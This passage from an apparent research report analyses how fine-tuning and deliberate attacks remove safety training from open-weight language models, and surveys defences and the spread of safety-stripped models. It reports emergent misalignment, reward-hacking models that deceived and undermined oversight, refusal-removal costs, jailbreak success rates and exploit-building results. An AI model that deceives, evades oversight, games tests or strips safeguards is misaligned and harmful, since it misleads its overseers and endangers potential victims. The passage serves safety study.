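In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also damage much more than refusals. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then wrote insecure code, but on unrelated questions it also told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough by themselves, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples was harming someone who had asked for help.

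The original rate of misaligned answers was 20%, but it came from eight questions the researchers had chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Later experiments that used bad advice instead of bad code produced higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice and 27% after bad sports advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

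Wang and colleagues found a likely mechanism inside GPT-4o, a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona" that became stronger in every misaligned copy they examined. Artificially strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment. This suggests that bad examples strengthen a character the model learned in pretraining, which then influences its answers to all sorts of questions.

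Studies disagree about how easily fine-tuning makes open models misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein compared two versions of each of 12 open models, one trained on insecure code and the other on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were consistently worse after training on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets, including bad advice, and found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger, which may be why only the largest models reacted to it.

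Domingues and colleagues scored each behavior by how much of the remaining room for misbehavior the fine-tuning used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives 50% of the time before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, the shift is 0.5. Averaged over eight behaviors, including deception, flattery and discrimination, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models shifted least, possibly because developers have learned to make alignment withstand fine-tuning. But the researchers suspect that Qwen3.8-27B shifted so little because of its unusual design and a training method that left much of its network untouched. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, barely shifted on most behaviors but shifted by 0.425 on deception.

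For the most part, only deliberately bad data seems to have these effects, which would make them matter little to people who modify models for ordinary purposes. Domingues and colleagues trained matching copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these hardly shifted. Wang and colleagues also saw no broad misalignment after training on good advice. Human-written data caused it only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

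There are two exceptions. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports 5.9% and 4.5% rates of misaligned answers after training on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and the other scatological. A more realistic danger comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it good answers. Wang and colleagues' models deceived more and undermined oversight more often after learning to cheat on real coding tasks, though they did not become broadly malicious. A software firm could cause the same behavior by training a coding model with a sloppy test, even if its data contained no bad examples.

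### What makes alignment last

If safety training is fragile because it comes late and changes little, a developer might do better to start earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by adding discussion of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data. After identical post-training, the model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, against 34% for a model with ordinary pretraining data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that behavior learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behavior learned later. These results are encouraging, but the post-training in the first experiment was done by the developer and meant to improve the model's behavior, which is not the aim of a modifier's fine-tuning.

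The chemistry experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to what a modifier does, and in that experiment values held up better than resistance to jailbreaks. Evidence about character, meaning principles that a developer trains into a model after pretraining, is more limited. Khursheed and colleagues trained a model on a constitution, and it stayed nearly as honest when later training broke its refusals. This suggests that some traits persist after others are lost, though the result comes from one model and one kind of later training.

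The training method also matters. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved a model's reasoning without weakening its safety. A plausible reason is that a model learning from its own attempts changes less than one fine-tuned to imitate someone else's text. Wang and colleagues' coding models show that reinforcement learning preserves safety only if the checks are hard to cheat.

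Several cheap repairs exist:

- **Adding safety examples to the new data.** When Qi and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, 250 examples cut its harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better, so the model stayed well short of its original 5.5%. Later results, such as those with the chemistry models, are stronger, and *DataRx* found that hard safety examples work better than easy ones.
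- **Retraining afterwards.** Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused with about 200 harmless examples. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests why so little is enough, namely that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the model and does not erase it.
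- **Stopping sooner.** Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the new task before they became misaligned. Of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, five could have stopped in time with at least 90% of the task learned.

Refusals are easy to break and easy to restore, since they can disappear after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples and return after training on a few safety examples. Accidental loss is therefore much less worrying than it first looks, provided that the modifier tests for it and repairs it, but nothing that comes with the weights makes a modifier do either. A repair can also seem to work when it hasn't. According to work that Domingues and colleagues cite, some interventions against emergent misalignment only hide it, and the model misbehaves again when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

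### Gaps in the measurements

Most of the evidence on harmless fine-tuning concerns refusal. Honesty, flattery and discrimination have been measured mainly in studies of emergent misalignment, where researchers deliberately used bad training data. The merging experiments measured refusals and toxic language but not honesty. In most tests for a model's own goals, researchers ask the model what it would do as ruler of the world or have it finish a sentence about betrayal. These tests show what a modified model writes about power, but they provide much less evidence of what it would do over a long task with real tools.

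Short tests can miss changes in a model's behavior. Models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most studies use, but their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

Nearly all these experiments also used copies that researchers made for the purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studied real ones, starting from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. But it used only a few well-documented copies of each model and deliberately included some whose makers had removed the refusals, so the sample can't show how common accidental loss is. Real copies may also have been changed several times. In a typical case, one person fine-tunes a model, another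 merges it with a different model, and a third quantizes the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that nobody has to test such a copy before people use it, and that each round of changes can take it further from the model the original developer tested.

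## Deliberate removal of safety training, and attempts to prevent it

Deliberately removing a model's refusals is cheap, and a careful modifier can leave most of the model's ability intact. Training methods meant to make refusals harder to remove have mostly failed against determined attackers. Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data has worked better, but it can only limit what a model knows.

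### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model turns each word or word fragment it processes into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where some concepts correspond to directions. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. A model refuses when its internal activity points strongly in that direction, and mostly answers when that component is absent.

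One direction in 4,096 is about 0.02% of the dimensions, so someone modifying the model can weaken refusal while barely affecting whatever it uses for grammar, chemistry or code. This fits the earlier finding that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Safety training teaches a model when to withhold an answer but leaves the answer in the weights, so a model that learned chemistry from an enormous amount of text needs very little further training to stop withholding it.

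A hobbyist could afford to remove the safety training of some open-weight models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3, a far more capable model, at about $1,200. Other researchers removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but a developer can withdraw such a service or refuse a customer.

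### How dangerous the stripped copies are

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap in five Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They asked each model 283 questions about biological weapons to find out how often it complied. To estimate what it knew, they used a separate set of harmless multiple-choice questions on related science, and counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that a refusal couldn't hide knowledge.

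The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while copies stripped of their safety training complied with up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Effective dangerous capability is accuracy times compliance. If every stripped copy complied 95% of the time, it would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a test of the released versions would have made them look about equally safe.

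Those products understate how much size matters, because guessing inflates them. With four options per question, a model that could answer 40% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 55%, and one that could answer 80% would score 85%. By this estimate, the largest model could answer twice as many questions without guessing as the smallest.

*TamperBench* covers more models and more kinds of tampering. It applied nine kinds, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate removal of safety training, to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It tried 40 variants of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. An automated grader then scored the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

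Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Some were base models, which had not been trained to refuse, but the chat models did little better. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defences, both base and chat versions scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size didn't help either. In a smaller trial of one attack, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.83.

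Careless removal of safety training can leave a model that agrees to harmful requests but is much less capable, and so of little use. When the researchers dropped their limit on lost accuracy and looked only for the highest harm score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Guessing would get about 10%, since most questions on that test have ten options.

Better methods of removing safety training do much less damage to a model's abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals by fine-tuning made answers to 100 trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. The losses were smaller in larger models, which are the most useful to an attacker. Editing the weights directly made almost no difference to the answers, which matches Halloran's finding that edited copies still followed instructions well.

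### GLM-5.3

The most alarming recent case concerns computer security. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which its Chinese developer Z.AI had released for anyone to download. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to trusted defenders because of its skill at building cyberattacks.

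GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed similarly. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, succeeded in none of those tasks. Yet GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

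Four successes in a hundred is weak evidence that a threshold has been crossed. A less formal trial is more persuasive. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files off the visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to limit who could use these abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues also report that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

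That comparison is weak evidence about which company trained its weights better, because Anthropic sells a closed rival to GLM-5.3 and protects Claude with filters outside the weights as well as with training. But a person who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only the weights, and an attack harms its victims just as much regardless of why nothing stopped it.

Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes fine-tuning the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its threshold for high biological risk.

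This was a sensible test and a fair argument for releasing gpt-oss. The argument holds even if the model's refusals can be removed, because gpt-oss was fairly weak. The developer of a model as capable as GLM-5.3 could not make the same argument. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run comparable tests on their own models.

### Training the weights to resist change

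A developer can try to make refusals survive by rehearsing the attack. In a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, the developer repeatedly simulates a modifier's fine-tuning during training, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack will achieve less next time. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

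average over simulated attacks a of H(a(w)) + k × D(w)

Here a(w) is the model after attack a, H is how harmful that model is, D is how much ordinary ability the defended model has lost, and k sets the balance between the two. The average includes only attacks that the developer thought of and was able to simulate, so the training offers no guarantee against others. Lowering H also tends to raise D, because weights that resist harmful changes may be worse at ordinary tasks.

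Other defences try to shape the weights so that training the model to give harmful answers also makes it less competent in general. A modifier who trains away the refusals would then end up with a broken model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested one defence of each kind and raised the success rate of harmful requests from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

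The results in *TamperBench* are no more encouraging. Under the worst attack, a published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88, which is a real improvement. But before any attack, its accuracy on the general test was about 18%, against 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

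The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, using the settings each defence's designers recommended. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, yet these models still averaged a harm score of at least 0.70 after deliberate attacks.

*TamperBench* cites a review by Casper and colleagues, who observed that designers of such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Independent testers have found resistance to only several hundred steps, probably because designers test their defences against the attacks they had in mind when they built them. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to the attack were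 enough to remove supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards.

### Spreading refusal through the model

Refusal may be fragile because it depends on one direction and a few opening words, so several methods try to make it depend on more. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that it can still refuse after starting to comply. ReFAT suppresses the refusal direction during safety training, which forces the model to learn to refuse without it. Circuit breakers train the model to disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers, regardless of how the prompt is worded.

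*TamperBench* includes the defences ReFAT, circuit breakers and CRL, an extension of circuit breakers. Only CRL showed any benefit, and only against accidental loss of safety training, which might happen when a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own notes. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. After deliberate attacks, both averaged 0.85.

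Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network at once and automatically changes the relevant ones, so someone removing a model's refusals doesn't need to know which weights they depend on. Spreading the refusals across many parts of the network may defeat an edit aimed at one spot, but as long as the model can still produce the harmful answer, fine-tuning can make that answer probable again.

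### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Pretraining data filtering avoids this problem by discarding text on a dangerous subject before training begins, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out text related to biological threats and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of biothreat-related text. This was more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pretraining had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

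Filtering lasts longer than refusal training because stripping a model's refusals only gives access to knowledge the model already has. If filtering has kept that knowledge out, the modifier has to find the right documents, know enough to choose them, and pay for much more training. Filtering also takes little computing power. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

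Casper and colleagues cite further work in which filtering substantially reduced knowledge of biological risks, but also a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. From the evidence so far, they conclude that removing whole fields of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, while removing niche topics does not. One possible reason is that a model can piece together a narrow topic from the related material that remains.

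*Deep Ignorance* found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search tool may recover much of what its developer left out. Filters also have to work across many languages, and a developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology. Finding a bug to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it, and both depend on programming skill, which is one of the main things customers want from a model. A developer could leave most virology out of a model's training and lose few customers, but leaving out whatever made GLM-5.3 good at attacking browsers would also make it a worse programmer.

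Filtering training data also cannot make a model honest, because lying requires no special knowledge that a developer could remove. A model can lie whenever it has a true answer and gives a different one. To prevent this by filtering, a developer would have to remove either the true answers or every text from which the model could learn that people say false things, including most novels, court reports and history. The resulting model would also be very bad at detecting fraud.

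The same is true of refusal. Any model that can answer a question can also refuse to, and a modifier can reverse the training that determines which it does. This fits the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, in which filtering for toxicity or for refusal of harmful requests did not produce durable safeguards. Adding text can shape dispositions more than removing it does, as in the experiment that added discussion of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, but a modifier can still train the model in the opposite direction.

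Filtering therefore does little to answer the claim that alignment is lost when people alter a model. If someone removes a filtered model's safety training, it will still lie, flatter or write threatening letters on request. But filtering can limit the worst harm such a copy could cause, at least in fields that a developer can leave out of the training data without making the model much less useful.

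### Why defenders are at a disadvantage

A defence in the weights has to withstand every attempt by everyone who ever downloads the model. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts, and 500 people each try once. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. In practice, most hobbyists use the same few public methods, so their attempts tend to fail together. This helps the defender until somebody publishes a method that works.

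Attackers can also take their time, because the weights stay the same while methods of attack improve. A defence that is adequate at release may no longer be so a year later. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may also find weaknesses in closed models by studying a similar open one.

The developer also cannot patch copies that people already hold. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for people's copies of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

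The developer also has little to gain. Most of its customers don't want to remove the model's safety training, so a defence against removal doesn't help them, and any loss of quality hurts them. A customer comparing TAR's version of Llama with the original would see the drop in accuracy immediately. Many customers also choose an open model to fine-tune it, and a defence that makes training backfire may interfere with that. The defence protects potential victims of fraud or cyberattacks, who don't pay the developer and may never have heard of it.

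So the customers whose demand is supposed to make AI safer have reason to prefer the less tamper-resistant model. A developer might still invest in defences out of conscience or to protect its reputation, and OpenAI did spend money attacking its own model. But these incentives are weaker than the one optimists rely on, which is that extra sales will cover the cost of safety.

### Whether defences need only deter hobbyists

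An optimist might argue that safeguards can be useful even if they can be removed. Casper and colleagues think the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. Most people who modify models are not spies or organised criminals. If removing the refusals cost $50,000 and took a year of expert work, hobbyists would give up, and the remaining attackers would be few enough for the police to deal with individually. Bengio and colleagues agree that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.

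The problem with this reply is that a stripped copy can be shared. If one person spends $1,200 on removing a model's refusals and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is 12 cents each. A defence that made removal a hundred times more expensive would raise the cost to $120,000, or $12 each. The users need no skill, because someone else has done the work. To keep a popular model intact, a defence would have to make removal cost more than any person or group was willing to spend on a copy they then gave away. Modifiers have already published thousands of models with their safeguards disabled.

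Present defences fall far short of that. *TamperBench* reports some success against a deliberately weakened attack, with short training and only 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the Llama-3-8B base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, the two defences the researchers had tuned left every model at 0.82 or higher. A hobbyist might train briefly to save money but has no reason to make 98% of the examples harmless. The weakened attack is more like the case of a company that accidentally includes a little harmful material in its training data, which Booster could help.

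The reply is stronger when the model lacks the dangerous knowledge itself. Restoring dangerous biology to a filtered model requires documents and judgment that few hobbyists have, and people who have them may be less inclined to post the result online. One person could still undo the filtering for everyone, but far fewer people are able to try.

Delay can also be useful even if the defence eventually fails. Because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, defenders had about five months to use it before a comparable open model appeared, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with it, according to Fasano and colleagues. A defence in the weights could give defenders similar time if it held for five months, but no published method of protecting refusals has come close to that under independent attack.

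*Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) observed that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. It is surely some evidence, since removing safety training from models had been cheap for more than two years by then. But it applies only to the models available at the time, which did not include GLM-5.3.

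## Who modifies open-weight models and how the modified copies spread

More than a thousand accounts have published models with their safeguards removed, and most have done so only once. A few volunteers then made most of the smaller copies that run on ordinary computers. Few of these people appear to run a business, so market pressure has little influence on them. Companies that adapt open models for their own products probably far outnumber them, but these companies have little reason to publish the results, and nobody has counted them.

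### Counting safety-stripped models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, has the fullest recent count. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. It found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that usually hold one model each). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest, from January 2024 to early March 2026, included 3,471 original safety-stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets.

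An "original" here is a model whose uploader removed the refusals. If two people strip the same Llama model, the results count as two originals. A compressed copy is a stripped model converted into a smaller or more convenient file, usually by quantizing it.

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, who remove refusals from open-weight models, and at least 1,011 repackagers, who release compressed copies of those models. Only 24% of the producers also repackage. About 61% of producers published a single model, while the 22 most prolific made 31% of all the originals. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies.

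The largest of the three repackagers made 2,905 copies. It takes requests from the public and automates much of the work. Another is a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the stripped ones were converted along with the rest. 10a Labs saw no sign that repackagers coordinate with producers. Repackagers download whatever a producer has posted and convert it.

Each original has about 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies a lot. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to just under two.

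A producer who has second thoughts cannot withdraw a model, because the copies are in other people's accounts. Copies also spread to other sites. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study of criminal use, Lin, Li and colleagues searched five other hosts for 11,598 Hugging Face models and found 33% of them.

Production of models with their refusals removed rose sharply after November 2025, when a free program reduced the job to one command. Until then, people had to know how a model worked inside or how to fine-tune it. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the change and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

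The program probably does not account for the whole rise. People used it to make about 54% of the originals in early 2026, but they also made about 155 a month in other ways, still well above 89. Some of that increase may be ordinary growth, since 89 is an average over nearly two years. The program seems to have kept people interested. About half of its users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

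A serious weakness of these counts is that GPT-5 sorted the candidates once and nobody checked a sample by hand. If it wrongly accepted one repository in ten, the true total would be about 11,100 instead of 12,360. Other errors make the counts too low. 10a Labs searched only one host, and its search terms would miss a stripped model whose maker did not advertise it as stripped. The search would also miss anything already deleted, which could understate activity in the earlier months.

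### Why the counts differ

An earlier survey, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to September 9, 2025. Its search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes models whose makers wanted a livelier fictional companion and did not change how the models refuse requests. It also includes models from 2023, which 10a Labs left out.

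Lin and colleagues had already counted 11,598 two months earlier because they included any model without safeguards, even a base model that never had safety training. In addition to using models' descriptions, they trained a neural network to infer from a model's ancestry whether it had safeguards. They reasoned that a model probably lacks safeguards if it was fine-tuned on toxic text or descends from a model whose safeguards were removed. In their tests, 84 of the models the network had identified as lacking safeguards answered 69% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

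A fourth count is more recent but lower. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, more than 6,500 models had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Uploaders choose whether to tag their models, so this is probably an undercount.

10a Labs' definition is the most useful of the four because only models that have lost their safety training matter to the open-weight objection. The studies still broadly agree. Compressed copies make up 67% of the models in 10a Labs' count and 75% in Lin and colleagues' count. The same repackager is the largest uploader in both 10a Labs' and Sokhansanj's data. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts receive 60.6% of the downloads and twenty receive 85.8%.

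Sokhansanj also tested whether stripped models comply with unsafe requests as advertised. Twenty modified models complied, fully or in part, with an average of 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, while five unmodified models complied with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgments of compliance matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

Some of the requests weren't dangerous by most people's standards but tested Chinese content rules, for example by asking for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence. But compliance with requests for plainly harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at the elderly, rose from about zero to more than 75%. The 80% figure may not hold for all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj picked the twenty from models that looked as if someone had stripped them.

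### Published models, downloads and use

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The 12,182 stripped originals, copies and merges make up only about 0.4% of that total.

Many of the 3 million are not language models, so a fairer comparison is with other modified language models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that people had made more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. According to 10a Labs' figures, about 3,700 stripped repositories descend from Qwen, roughly 3% of that total. Stripped models also seem to be a minority of new uploads. Uploads of stripped models from all families peaked at about 1,000 a month in early 2026. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report in which Qwen alone gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day,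 or around 6,000 a month.

The number of repositories shows how much people publish but is a poor guide to use, because a typical repository has very few users. Hugging Face reported in March that about half of all models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads in total. theCUBE Research puts the share much higher, at 85.6% for 2026, and reports that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads.

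Download counts are a closer measure of use, but they are still misleading. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face records a download when a computer requests certain files, and does not remove automated requests or repeat visits by the same user. A test system that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches a model once and serves a million customers from its own machines adds only one. *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns of both distortions but finds that other available usage data show the same trends as downloads. Downloads are therefore probably good enough to show which models are popular, but not how many people use them.

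With that caution, stripped models seem to have a modest audience. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, while a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million. Lin and colleagues report much larger numbers because their study uses a broader definition. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, but five base models account for some 50 million of those. Their figure of "over 19 million installs" is for one of these five, a model from the French company Mistral that had no refusals to strip.

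Evidence of actual use is scarce because outsiders can't see what runs on a private computer. The best available evidence comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which scanned the internet over 293 days and found 175,108 computers running Ollama that their owners had left open to outsiders. At least 201 of them, about 0.1%, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The share running models without safeguards could be far higher, because the scan could read only the instructions that a computer revealed, and a model that never refuses doesn't need such instructions.

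### What people want the models for

Uploaders advertise sex and fiction much more often than crime. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the 11,598 models they studied for keywords and found erotic role-play in 30%, offensive cybersecurity in under 4% and medical advice or anatomy in about 3%. The largest category was general unrestricted content, at 44%. A model could fall into several categories, and the descriptions include only what uploaders chose to write.

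Applications are better evidence of what people do with the models. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and identified 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called all the others "ambiguous", a category that includes both tools for summarising documents and tools for probing networks.

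Lin and colleagues found a much lower rate. Two security professionals read 229 such applications and judged 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and most of the rest seemed benign. At that rate, 10a Labs' 1,643 applications would include about 100 malicious ones, not 411. The gap may be partly due to the studies' different dates and to 10a Labs' search, which covered types of application as well as model names. But human reviewers who agreed with each other are more trustworthy than a classifier that nobody checked, so 25% is probably a high estimate.

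Most of these applications probably have few users. They average seven stars each, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, for a total of about 11,600. Developers released about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024. That number began to climb in mid-2025 and reached between 140 and 188 a month by the end of the year. The climb began before the one-command program appeared, so a shortage of stripped models evidently had not held developers back. 10a Labs attributes the growth to Ollama, which had made the models easier to install. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

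People who modify models mostly talk about freedom and quality. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a hobbyist forum, found 34 comments on censorship, and in 26 of them, the commenter said models shouldn't be censored. One commenter believed uncensored models reason better. Others thought they reflect people more faithfully, including their bad side, and could help people study how others think. The programmer who wrote a popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine", and that this does not make the model a criminal's tool.

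Some professional uses are plausible. A security tester may need a working attack to show a client weaknesses in its network, and a doctor may have good reason to ask about lethal doses, but models with safeguards can refuse both. Curiosity also seems to be a motive. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that 28% of the people surveyed had deliberately tricked hosted chatbots into answering requests they would normally refuse. They cited entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and getting specific information about equally often. These users did not modify any weights, but people who download a model with its safeguards removed may well have similar reasons.

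### What different modifiers have to lose

The people who alter open-weight models differ greatly in how exposed they are to customers, insurers and courts.

**Anonymous hobbyists** make most of the original modified models. They sell nothing, so they have no customers to lose and no business to insure. Anyone who wanted to sue one would first have to identify them. Sokhansanj searched public records for one of the best-known repackagers and found only a tentative name. A hobbyist who has published a single model can abandon the account without losing much, but one with dozens of models has a following and might care what other hobbyists think.

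**Volunteer repackagers** have no customers either, but the biggest have built up years of work and an audience that relies on them. Three accounts make half of the copies, so a host that wanted to slow the spread would have few people to deal with. This might not gain the host much time, because the work is largely automatic and the thousand or so smaller repackagers could take it over. The rest of the field would also find repackagers hard to do without. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that many of these developers spend their time compressing and adapting other people's models.

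**Firms that sell unrestricted access** have income and usually a public name. One company described by 10a Labs paid a well-known producer to make a stripped model, and sells access to its unrestricted models from $0.20 per million input tokens. The company says the commissioned model refuses only 2.2% of requests. Volunteers have since made 73 copies of it, so closing the company would not remove the model. Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 web services that run on models without safeguards. About 37 charge users, and one, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, sells memberships from $19.99 a month. An insurer or a court could put pressure on such firms, but their customers are paying for models without safeguards, which optimists about market pressure expect customers to reject.

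Mainstream sellers mostly don't offer models whose safeguards have been removed. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one such model among the 529 on offer at a large marketplace for AI models.

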